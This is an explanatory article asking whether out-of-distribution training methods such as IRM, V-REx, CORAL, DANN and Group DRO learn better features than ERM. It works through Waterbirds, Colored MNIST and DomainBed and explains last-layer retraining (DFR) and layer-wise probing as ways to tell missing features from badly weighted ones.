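# Do out-of-distribution generalisation methods learn better features than empirical risk minimisation?

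## The question and the training methods being compared

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a trained model's ability to stay accurate on data that differ from its training data. Many training methods have been designed to improve it. Their proponents usually argue that these methods lead a neural network to learn better features, meaning properties of the input that keep predicting the right answer when circumstances change. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), supposedly learns whatever predicts the answer in the training data, whether or not it is useful elsewhere. Studies from 2020 onwards cast doubt on this contrast, finding that ERM often learns the useful features too and that the special methods mostly change how heavily the network weighs them.

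A small image collection, Waterbirds, is a standard example of the problem. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list the sizes of the four resulting groups as 3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057 images. Under the 95-to-5 recipe they fall out like this:

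| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that ignores the bird and labels every picture with water a waterbird is right on 4,555 of these 4,795 images (95%) and wrong on the other 240. Real networks fail less completely. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, with ERM and measured 97.3% average test accuracy, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four groups.

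### ERM, environments and groups

ERM takes $n$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, each an input with its label, and a loss $\ell$ that grows as a prediction gets worse. It then searches for the predictor $f$ with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_f \; \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \ell(f(x_2), y_2) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

Every example counts equally in this average, so the 56 waterbirds on land have only about 1.2% of the weight in the Waterbirds objective. A network can do badly on them without raising the average much.

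The reasoning behind ERM assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. A distribution shift is any breach of that assumption. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes the data as a mixture of environments, which it calls "domains", such as hospitals or cameras, each with its own distribution $P_e$. The proportions of the mixture differ between training and test data. When the test environments never occur in training, the problem is domain generalisation, and the usual aim is high average accuracy in the new environments. When the test environments all occur in training but in different proportions, *WILDS* calls the problem subpopulation shift, and the usual aim is high accuracy on the part of the data where the model does worst. Waterbirds is an example of subpopulation shift. Its background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in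 the training data but not reliably in the test data. The bird is the core feature, because its relation to the label holds in both. The data are divided into groups, each containing the examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes covariate shift, a change in which inputs appear, from concept shift, a change in how likely each label is for a given input. The distinction matters because some methods address only one of the two.

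### Two possible causes of failure

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) write a classifier as $f = w \circ \phi$, where the feature extractor $\phi$ turns the input into a vector of features and $w$ turns that vector into a prediction. In the networks discussed here, $w$ is usually the final linear layer and $\phi$ is everything before it.

This split allows two explanations when a network mistakes a gull in a forest for a landbird. The network may never have learned the core feature, so that nothing in $\phi(x)$ distinguishes a gull from a woodpecker, or it may have learned the feature but given it too little weight in the final layer relative to the background. For example, suppose the bird contributes $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, the background contributes $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land, and a positive total means "waterbird".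 If the final layer weights the bird by 1 and the background by 2, a waterbird on land scores $1 - 2 = -1$ and is misclassified. Raising the bird's weight above 2 corrects the error without any new feature, but no choice of weights would help if the extractor carried no bird signal.

Both faults give the same low worst-group accuracy, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. Fixing a missing feature requires changing the extractor, through either the data or the way the whole network trains, while fixing a badly weighted feature requires changing only one linear layer. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, report that it is widely believed that networks fail out of distribution because ERM does not learn the invariant features, their name for core features. They also cite several later works that found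 good features already present in ERM-trained networks. Kirichenko and colleagues, who belong to that later group, retrain only the last layer and leave the extractor unchanged.

"Better features" is ambiguous, because a feature extractor can improve either by gaining a core feature it lacked or by losing a spurious one it had. Most arguments for the methods below are about losing spurious features.

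### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method that did most to frame the debate. Its running example is a classifier of cows and camels. Most cows in the training photographs stand in green pastures, so a network can minimise its error by classifying green landscapes as cows, and it then fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, with 80% of the cows on pasture in one and 90% in the other. The difference is evidence that the link between cows and grass is spurious, but ERM loses this evidence because it pools and shuffles the data.

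Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to use the clue. It looks for an extractor on top of which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every training environment. With $R_e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, the problem is

$$\min_{\phi,\,w} \; \sum_{e} R_e(w\circ\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\phi) \;\text{ for every } e.$$

This is a problem on two levels, since each constraint contains a minimisation of its own, and it is hard to solve for a deep network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1. It fixes the classifier to the number 1, lets $\phi$ stand for the whole network up to its output score, and adds an invariance penalty:

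$$\min_{\phi} \; \sum_{e} \Big( R_e(\phi) + \lambda\, \big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}\, R_e(w\cdot\phi)\big\|^2 \Big)$$

The penalty is the squared slope of each environment's loss with respect to the scale of the score. If the slope is zero in an environment, slightly stretching or shrinking the score would not reduce the loss there. A slope of zero in every environment therefore means that the same scale suits all of them. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ERM.

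A small example from the paper shows why IRM would be expected to change the features. A cause $x_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The target $y$ equals $x_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and an effect $x_2$ equals $y$ plus noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of $y$ from both inputs puts weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $x_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $x_2$. The weight on $x_2$ is therefore 0.91 in an environment where $\sigma^2 = 10$ and 0.95 in one where $\sigma^2 = 20$. ERM on the pooled data puts almost all its weight on $x_2$, so its error can grow without bound if something later disturbs $x_2$. The best linear prediction from $x_1$ alone gives it weight 1 in both environments. The extractor has to drop $x_2$ to meet the IRM constraint and still predict $y$.

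Arjovsky and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear models. Their theorem requires sufficiently varied environments, and the number required grows with the dimension of the input. They could not prove a counterpart for nonlinear networks, so the case for expecting invariant features in deep networks rested on experiments and an analogy with the linear case. They also identified cases in which ERM should do well, especially when the network can represent a predictor that makes no errors in any environment.

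The best-known of those experiments uses Colored MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in red or green. The label is 0 for digits 0 to 4 and 1 for digits 5 to 9, except that a random 25% of the labels are flipped. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. In training, a rule based on colour is right 85% of the time on average, while a rule that identifies every shape correctly is right only 75% of the time, so ERM favours colour. The IRMv1 penalty discourages the use of colour because the best size for a colour-only score differs between the training environments. Under the usual logistic loss, it is $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ in the first and $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.20$ in the second, so no single score has zero penalty in both. The best size for a shape-only score is $\ln(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.10$ in both.

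In the 2019 results, ERM reached 17.1% accuracy in the test environment and IRM reached 66.9%, compared with 73.0% for a network that saw only greyscale images. These figures fitted the expectation that IRM learns features that ERM does not, but they could also arise if the ERM network had learned a usable shape feature and gave colour more weight.

### Risk extrapolation

Krueger and colleagues kept the aim of invariance and replaced the penalty with a simpler one. Their V-REx (variance risk extrapolation) adds the variance of the losses across the $m$ training environments:

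$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. At $\beta = 0$ this is ERM over the environments, and a larger $\beta$ puts more weight on making the losses equal. In Colored MNIST, the colour rule errs on 20% of one training environment and 10% of the other, whereas the shape rule errs on 25% of both. A large $\beta$ therefore favours the shape rule, although it is worse in each environment. V-REx can thus deliberately raise the loss on the easiest environment, in the hope that a loss which differs little between the training environments will also change little when a shift in the same direction becomes more extreme. The word "extrapolation" refers to this hope.

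V-REx also has a causal justification. For linear models, equal squared-error losses provably force the predictor to rely on the true causes of the label, provided that the environments include three distinct interventions on each input. Unlike IRM, V-REx also responds to covariate shift, since a change in how often different inputs appear can raise the loss in one environment even when the best prediction rule stays the same. However, V-REx copes less well than IRM when some environments have noisier labels. If the labels in one hospital are less reliable, for example, the losses there cannot fall to the level of the others, and the penalty can push the network towards equally bad predictions everywhere.

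### Matching features across environments

An older family of methods directly constrains the feature extractor's output, making its distribution similar across environments. These methods were developed for domain adaptation, where the learner has labelled data from a source environment and unlabelled data from the target. In domain generalisation, no target data is available during training, so researchers match the feature distributions of the training environments to one another instead.

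CORAL (correlation alignment) compares covariances, which record how pairs of features vary together. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, added this term to the ordinary classification loss:

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_S - C_T\rVert_F^2$$

$C_S$ and $C_T$ are the covariance matrices of the $d$ features in the source and target data, and the double bars with subscript $F$ mean squaring every entry of the difference and adding up the results. The term alone would be useless, because a network could reduce it to zero by mapping every image to the same point. Sun and Saenko expected that training on both losses would give features that separate the classes and also work in the target environment. When they fine-tuned a network on Amazon product photographs without the term, the distance between its features for those photographs and for webcam images grew to more than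 100 times the distance under CORAL. They took this as a sign that plain fine-tuning overfits the features to the source.

Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) use a second classifier in place of a fixed distance. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, attached to the feature extractor both the usual label predictor and a domain classifier, which guesses the environment of each example from its features. Write $L_y$ for the label loss and $L_d$ for the loss of the domain classifier. The extractor and the label predictor minimise

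$$L_y - \lambda L_d,$$

while the domain classifier minimises $L_d$. The two sides pull against each other, and the extractor ends up with features from which the environment is hard to guess. In code this takes one extra component, a layer that passes features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient, the correction signal that runs backwards through the network during training.

The expectation that feature matching would learn better features came from theory. Ganin and colleagues built on a bound by Ben-David and co-workers, which limits the error in the target environment to the sum of the error in the source environment, a measure of how well a classifier can tell the two environments apart, the combined error of the best single classifier for both, and terms that shrink with more data. Matching makes the environments harder to tell apart, but it can also raise the combined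 error of the best classifier, and the bound then guarantees little. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, the core feature $x_1$ has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so a method that equalises feature distributions would penalise its use. Arjovsky and colleagues made this objection, and Krueger and colleagues added that matched features are also misleading when the proportions of the labels differ between environments.

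### Group DRO and reweighting

The remaining methods leave invariance aside and change how much each part of the data counts. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) requires a group label for every training example and minimises the loss of the worst-off group:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

Here $\hat P_g$ is the training data of group $g$, and the expression after the maximum is that group's average loss. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss as training proceeds, and scales each update of the network by the weight of the group used to compute it. Simple reweighting fixes the weights in advance, usually at the inverse of each group's share of the data, so in Waterbirds one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. In practice,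 one implements this by drawing training examples from each group with equal probability.

Group DRO might be expected to produce a different network from ERM because the background rule has a very high loss on waterbirds in forests, which makes it a poor solution once that group sets the objective. Sagawa and colleagues wrote that Group DRO "can prevent models from learning pre-specified spurious correlations". But a large network can fit every training example, and its loss is then close to zero for each group, which makes it nearly optimal for both ERM and Group DRO. On CelebA, described below, both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group under standard settings. Group DRO did better only with much stronger regularisation, either a heavy penalty on large weights or stopping training early. After tuning, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for reweighting and 91.4%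 for Group DRO. Here too, the gain could come from a better-weighted final layer as easily as from a better extractor.

Arjovsky and colleagues had already argued that worst-case objectives of this type cannot find invariant features in general. They showed that, under mild conditions, the solution is also a stationary point (a point of zero slope) of some weighted average of the environments' losses. In their linear example, a model that minimises any such average still relies on $x_2$. Sagawa and colleagues replied in part with a counterexample showing that for networks, whose loss surfaces are not bowl-shaped, the Group DRO solution need not minimise any weighted average.

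### The standard datasets

Besides Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, the literature often uses CelebA and MultiNLI. The usual task in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, is to tell blond hair from dark, with gender as the spurious feature. Blond men are the smallest group, at 1,387 of 162,770 training images. In MultiNLI, a text dataset, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction.

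DomainBed is a test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz assembled from seven image datasets. Models are trained on all but one of a dataset's environments and tested on the one left out.

- Colored MNIST varies the link between colour and label, as above.
- Rotated MNIST turns the digits by angles from 0 to 75 degrees.
- PACS shows the same classes of object as photographs, art, cartoons and sketches.
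- VLCS combines photographs from four older collections.
- Office-Home shows everyday objects in four visual styles.
- Terra Incognita holds pictures of wild animals from automatic cameras at different sites.
- DomainNet is a larger set of objects in six styles.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the suite to compare methods on equal terms, and in 2020 they found that well-tuned ERM matched the rest.

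WILDS contains ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice. The tasks include detecting tumours in tissue slides from a hospital absent from training, identifying animal species in pictures from new cameras, detecting toxicity in comments that mention different demographic groups, and classifying land use in satellite images from later years and several regions. Koh and colleagues included a dataset only if the shift lowered accuracy substantially. They also warned that robustness to artificial shifts, such as recoloured digits or pasted backgrounds, may not carry over to natural ones. Much of the evidence about features comes from Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, where, unlike in tissue slides, the experimenter knows which feature is core and which is spurious.

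## How features are tested separately from the classifier

Test accuracy alone can't show whether a network lacks a core feature or just gives it too little weight. To find out, researchers usually keep the rest of the network fixed and train a new final layer on data in which the spurious feature no longer helps predict the label. If the new layer does well on every group, the network had already learned the features the task needs.

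### Deep feature reweighting step by step

Kirichenko and colleagues proposed this as a training method called deep feature reweighting (DFR). Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) then used it in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* to test features separately from the classifier. On Waterbirds, the test works as follows.

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary, imbalanced training set. No group labels are needed.
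2. Discard the final layer and freeze everything before it. Run the held-out images through the frozen extractor and store the resulting features, 2,048 numbers per image for a ResNet-50.
3. Balance the held-out data by keeping every example of the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each other group. The background now says nothing about the bird.
4. Rescale each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and fit a logistic regression that predicts the label.
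5. Repeat the draw and the fit until there are ten regressions on ten different balanced subsets, and average their weights.
6. Put the averaged layer on top of the frozen extractor and report worst-group accuracy on the test set.

With labels $y_i$ coded as $+1$ and $-1$, each regression solves

$$\min_{w,b}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top\phi(x_i)+b)}\big)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

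The last term is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and it pushes many weights to exactly zero. The balanced Waterbirds set has only about 500 images for 2,048 features, so an unpenalised regression can fit noise. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.9% to 87.7%. The penalty strength $\lambda$ is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the regression on half of the validation data, chose the $\lambda$ with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted on both halves. On CelebA, averaging three regressions instead of using one raised the score from 85% to 88.6%. A DFR score therefore depends on the fitting procedure as well as the features, and when different papers test different extractors, a gap of a few points may come from the procedure alone.

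The new layer should also be fitted on data that the feature extractor was not trained on. A network trained on a few images of waterbirds on land may give those images different features from new images of the same group, so a layer fitted on them would face a distribution shift at test time. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced set from the training data rather than held-out data, the score dropped from 92.9% to 90.2% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 80.7% on CelebA.

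*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) uses "DFR" only for retraining the last layer on group-balanced data, and "last-layer retraining" for any refit of that layer on held-out data. Last-layer retraining can help even when the held-out data are imbalanced, but measuring features requires group-balanced data, because the background still helps predict the label in imbalanced data and a layer fitted to them can rely on it.

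Izmailov and colleagues measure each network's worst-group accuracy twice, once as trained and once after DFR refits the final layer. Suppose a special method scores 90% as trained and ERM scores 70%, but both score 91% after DFR. The special method then learned a better final layer, but its features were no better for this task. If the 20-point gap remained after DFR, the difference would come from the feature extractor.

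### Decoding the spurious feature

An extractor can get a high DFR score and still encode the background, since the new layer may not use it. To measure how much background information remains, Izmailov and colleagues ran a second version, s-DFR, in which the linear classifier predicts the spurious attribute instead of the label. On Waterbirds, it predicts land or water from the frozen network's features. An extractor that encoded nothing about the background would score about 50%.

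The measure can't reliably detect small differences. Izmailov and colleagues suspected that blanking out random blocks of the training images, a form of data augmentation, would make a network rely more on the background, because a block can hide a whole bird more easily than a whole landscape. The s-DFR score was 91.8% with this augmentation and 91.4% with no augmentation. The second score varied by about 0.5 points between runs, so the difference is too small to show whether they were right.

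### Fitting the final layer with data from the test environment

DFR suits datasets like Waterbirds, where every group occurs in training. In domain generalisation the test environment is entirely new, and there are no groups to balance. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, devised a test for that setting and ran it on datasets from DomainBed. They compared three ways of training a ResNet-50:

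| Procedure | Data for the extractor | Data for the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ERM | Training environments | Training environments |
| Refitted final layer | Training environments | Training and test environments |
| Whole network with test data | Training and test environments | Training and test environments |

Rosenfeld and colleagues call the last two "cheating" because domain generalisation forbids labelled data from the test environment. They held back a fifth of each environment's images for scoring, so no procedure was scored on images it had trained on. If ERM features failed to carry over to the new environment, refitting the final layer should improve little on ordinary ERM and stay far behind the network that trained on everything. If the final layer was the main limitation, refitting it should close most of the gap between ordinary ERM and that network, and in these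 experiments it usually did.

The third procedure estimates the best result that could be expected, which a DFR score alone does not. Without that estimate, a worst-group accuracy of 75% could mean either poor features or a hard task. In some experiments, Kirichenko and colleagues obtained their own estimate by training and testing a network on images without the spurious feature.

### A worked example on Colored MNIST

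Colored MNIST is simple enough to do the retraining by hand. Let $s=+1$ if the shape indicates a digit from 5 to 9 and $-1$ otherwise, let $c$ code the colour in the same way, and let $y$ be the label. Suppose that the extractor outputs exactly $s$ and $c$. In the pooled training data the shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and the colour 85%. The two labels are about equally common, and once the label is known, errors in the shape are independent of errors in the colour. The log-odds of the label are then a sum:

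$$\ln\frac{P(y=+1\mid s,c)}{P(y=-1\mid s,c)} = s\,\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25}+c\,\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15}\approx 1.10\,s+1.73\,c .$$

ERM with the logistic loss finds these weights. Whenever shape and colour disagree, the colour wins, because 1.73 is larger than 1.10. Every prediction therefore follows the colour, and accuracy in the test environment is 10%, the rate at which colour agrees with the label there. (The real ERM network of Arjovsky and colleagues did somewhat better, so it did not follow colour quite every time.)

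If we freeze the extractor and refit the two weights on data in which colour agrees with the label half the time, the weight on colour becomes $\ln(0.5/0.5)=0$ and the weight on shape stays at 1.10. The classifier then predicts from shape alone and is right 75% of the time in any environment. Worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 75%, even though the features have not changed.

An extractor that outputs only the colour would also have scored 10% before the refit. After the refit it would score 50%, because it gives the classifier no other feature to use. The refit therefore distinguishes two networks that have the same ordinary test accuracy.

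The example also shows that the choice of data for the refit matters. If the classifier were refitted on data from the test environment alone, the weight on colour would be $\ln(0.1/0.9)\approx-2.20$. It would predict the opposite of the colour and be right 90% of the time, even with the colour-only extractor. A spurious feature would therefore score well because it is reliably wrong. Rosenfeld and colleagues pooled the test environment with the training environments, which avoids the problem here. With equal numbers from all three environments, colour agrees with the label 60% of the time and gets a weight of 0.41, so the classifier follows shape when the two disagree. With the colour-only extractor, accuracy in the test environment falls back to 10%. Pooling works here as long as colour agrees with the label between 25% and 75% of the time in the combined data, but there is no guarantee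 of a similar balance in photographs.

Kirichenko and colleagues ran the experiment with real networks on another version of the dataset, which has five pairs of digits and five colours. A network trained on this version without any link between colour and label reaches 94.5%, so their figures are not comparable with the 75% above.

### Three meanings of "better features"

A core feature is linearly decodable if a linear layer can recover it from the extractor's output. DFR measures this decodability, and shape is decodable throughout the worked example.

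Researchers test separately whether the trained classifier uses the feature, by leaving the network unchanged and altering the input. Kirichenko and colleagues took photographs from nine broad classes and swapped the backgrounds. The prediction stayed the same for 87.5% of the images when the final layer had been fitted to ordinary photographs, and for 92.4% when it had been fitted to photographs with random backgrounds. Both classifiers had the same extractor, so they differed only in how they used its features.

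Tests on altered inputs can mislead, however. In the Dominoes datasets, each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 on top, which is the spurious feature, and a second picture below, which determines the label. When the top half is blacked out, the network may still react to it, because a black half looks more like a 1 than a 0 (a 1 has fewer white pixels). Kirichenko and colleagues gave this as the reason for also decoding the core feature from the network.

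In the strictest sense, a training method learns better features only if its extractor contains information that the ERM extractor lacked. A higher DFR score does not establish this. Suppose an extractor outputs two numbers $a$ and $b$, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the label is their product. Logistic regression on $a$ and $b$ gives both a weight of zero and does no better than chance. If another method trains an extractor that also outputs $ab$, the score rises to 100% because a linear layer can use $ab$ directly. The second extractor still contains no new information, since $ab$ can be computed from $a$ and $b$.

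If an OOD method outperforms ERM as trained but only matches it after DFR is applied to both, the method improved only how the classifier uses the features. If it still outperforms ERM after DFR, it made the core feature easier to decode, but further tests are needed to show that the ERM network lacked the information.

### The probe needs extra data

DFR uses group labels, which ERM does not, and Rosenfeld's refit uses labelled examples from an environment that should be unknown. A high score after either refit therefore shows how accurate a classifier on those features can be, which may be far more accurate than anyone could achieve without such data. Features can still be compared fairly if every extractor gets the same refit on the same data, as in the experiments by Izmailov and colleagues.

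Kirichenko and colleagues tested how much the ERM features contribute to DFR's accuracy, beyond the effect of the balanced validation data, by training larger parts of the network on those data. Training all layers from scratch gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA. Fine-tuning all layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, gave 89.3% and 84.4%. DFR reached 92.9% and 88.3%, so the features learned on the imbalanced training set did contribute, though on Waterbirds the gain over the fine-tuned network was less than four points.

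Held-out data can also differ from the training data in ways unrelated to the spurious feature. In the WILDS satellite images, the training set predates 2016, and the validation and test images come from 2016 and 2017. A layer refitted on validation images adapts to the later years as well as to the balance of regions. Izmailov and colleagues gave this as the reason DFR improved even the best Group DRO networks on this dataset but not on the others.

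### The probe has only linear access

A linear probe misses information that the features encode nonlinearly, as with $a$ and $b$ above, so a low score is weak evidence that the information is absent. One control is to repeat the test with a small neural network as the probe. If the result hardly changes, the low score was not due to the probe being linear.

A more flexible probe brings the opposite risk, which is that it learns the task itself instead of reading off what the extractor has learned. Researchers who probe language models have dealt with this problem at length. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on a control task with random labels. When the real task is to name each word's part of speech, for example, the control gives every distinct word a random tag and keeps it fixed. The difference between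 the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{real}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{control}} .$$

On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy, which supports using linear probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the answer to the concern that a probe may succeed because of its own capacity.

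*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses both controls. In its parity task, where the answer is whether a count is odd or even, probes trained on the true answers were right at least 99.97% of the time, while probes trained on shuffled answers were right between 49.8% and 50.2% of the time. In a separate analysis, replacing linear probes with small neural networks changed the scores by at most a few points where the linear probes had done well, and gave no improvement where they had done badly.

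Control tasks assume that only the probe can learn random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned this assumption after finding that its probe reached 74.5% accuracy on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real ones. This gap would usually mean that its probe was the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. Features that identify each word make any fixed word-to-tag table easier to learn, so high control accuracy is not necessarily due to the probe.

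Memorisation is less of a concern for DFR because the probe is linear and is scored on unseen test images. The features could still be useful for reasons unrelated to the training being studied.

### Wide and pretrained layers can pass without relevant learning

A linear classifier can combine a layer's thousands of features in many ways, and some combinations may separate the classes even if the network never learned the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues measured this on Dominoes. They trained a network only on the spurious top halves, which showed zeros and ones, and then refitted the final layer on complete images whose label depended on the bottom half. The refitted classifier distinguished coats from dresses with 92.1% accuracy, although the network's original training had included neither. Accuracy was 92.5% for the digits 7 and 9, but only 61.4% for cars and trucks.

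The baseline for these datasets is thus about 92% or 61%, which in the first two cases is well above the 50% expected from guessing. ERM networks beat this baseline on all three datasets when the spurious feature agreed with the label 95% or 99% of the time. When the agreement was 100%, they clearly beat it only on the 7s and 9s, with 99% against 92%. On the clothes and the vehicles, the refit did no better than transfer from zeros and ones, so a good score there is no evidence that the network had learned the core feature from its training images.

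Pretraining raises the same problem on a larger scale. Most Waterbirds experiments start from a network trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. Izmailov and colleagues applied DFR to such a network without first training it on Waterbirds and measured 88.2% worst-group accuracy, compared with 92.9% after ERM training on Waterbirds. The ERM training therefore added only about five points, and they concluded that Waterbirds should not be the main benchmark for feature learning. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues measured 73.1% before ERM training and 88.3% after it, so training can make a larger difference there.

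Rosenfeld and colleagues considered an extreme form of this objection, that a pretrained network is so large that a linear layer on top can fit almost any function. They ran the refit on pretrained features that had not been trained on the dataset's own environments, and accuracy was poor. When they narrowed the feature layer, accuracy fell to varying degrees and the refit's advantage over ordinary ERM shrank in the narrowest layers, but the general pattern held. Width therefore accounts for part of the advantage, and ERM training accounts for much of the rest.

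### Probing earlier layers

All of these tests use the features just before the final layer. If a network computed a core feature halfway through and lost it later, the tests would record it as missing. Running the same test at each layer can show where this happens. Each layer's output is a function of the output before it, so later layers can rearrange or discard information about the input but cannot add any. If accuracy rises with depth, the network is making the feature easier to read. If accuracy falls, the network is discarding the feature or making it harder to read.

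*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) extends DFR to all layers. The method joins the features from every layer into one vector and fits a linear classifier on balanced data, using a penalty that favours few features. It then keeps the features with the largest weights and fits a new classifier to those. Worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA but fell from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. It rose from 67.3% to 69.7% on HAM10000, a set of skin images, but the variation between runs was about as large as the gain. Most of the selected features came from the later layers, so the usual test, which uses only the last layer's features, left out little useful information in these networks.

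Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, found larger differences by fitting a separate linear probe to each layer and keeping the best. With plenty of data from the shifted distribution, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat the last feature layer by 16.8 points on Colored MNIST and by 6.3 on a version of CelebA with several spurious features. For vision transformers, the differences ranged from $-0.2$ to $+1.3$ points. Earlier layers often have more features, but the pattern was similar when Uselis and Oh controlled for the number of features and when they used non-linear probes. In this experiment they picked the best layer using the test data, which somewhat favours the earlier layers but is unlikely to account for the whole 16.8-point difference.

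On Waterbirds, the result depended on the data used to train the probe. Probes trained on group-balanced data scored 93.9% on the last feature layer and 94.0% on the layer before it, while probes trained on the original imbalanced data scored 79.4% and 86.7%. The last layer therefore held about as much usable information about the birds as the layer before it, but a probe trained on imbalanced data made more errors with it. Uselis and Oh suggest that the last layer's features are over-specialised to the training set, perhaps because the network has memorised the minority examples.

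An ordinary DFR score is therefore a lower bound on what a network has learned. An OOD method that raises the score may have led the network to learn a feature that ERM does not, or it may have kept the later layers from discarding a feature that both networks compute. Probing the earlier layers of the ERM network can help distinguish these cases.

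## What networks trained by ERM have learned

Most of the evidence that ERM networks learn core features comes from two sets of experiments from 2022. Kirichenko and colleagues used datasets with a known spurious feature, and Rosenfeld and colleagues used environments that were not in the training data. Both groups concluded that the final layer was usually the weak point. Later work on skin images and on small language models found cases where a new final layer was not enough.

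### Waterbirds with the background removed

Kirichenko and colleagues made three versions of the Waterbirds training set, in which the background matched the bird (water for waterbirds, land for landbirds) in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on each version with ERM, and a fourth network on birds against plain grey. They measured worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and on test images with a grey background.

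| Training images | Ordinary test images | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

As the correlation rises from 50% to 100%, accuracy on ordinary images falls by more than 53 points, while accuracy on the grey images hardly changes. Even the network trained without any images of waterbirds on land can tell the birds apart almost as well as a network trained only on birds.

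The network in the bottom row was trained on grey images, so it could not have learned to link landbirds with land. It still scored only 75.2% on ordinary images, about the same as the network trained with the 95% correlation. An unfamiliar background can evidently lower accuracy even when the network has learned no rule about it, so a low ordinary test score does not by itself show that a network has learned to link birds with backgrounds.

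Kirichenko and colleagues found the same pattern when the network had to classify the background and the bird was the spurious feature. When the two were perfectly correlated in the training data, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on images without a bird. The networks had therefore also learned to recognise backgrounds, even though their predictions were swayed by the birds.

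A further measurement suggests why a new final layer can repair such a network. A Waterbirds network gave a complete image a score close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the landscape alone. The network apparently processes the two almost independently and adds the results at the end, much as in the gull example. If so, changing the final layer's weights can reduce the background's influence without damaging the signal from the bird.

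Refitting the final layer with DFR raised worst-group accuracy on all four standard benchmarks tested. CivilComments is the WILDS dataset of toxic and harmless comments.

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DFR | Average, ERM | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
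| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

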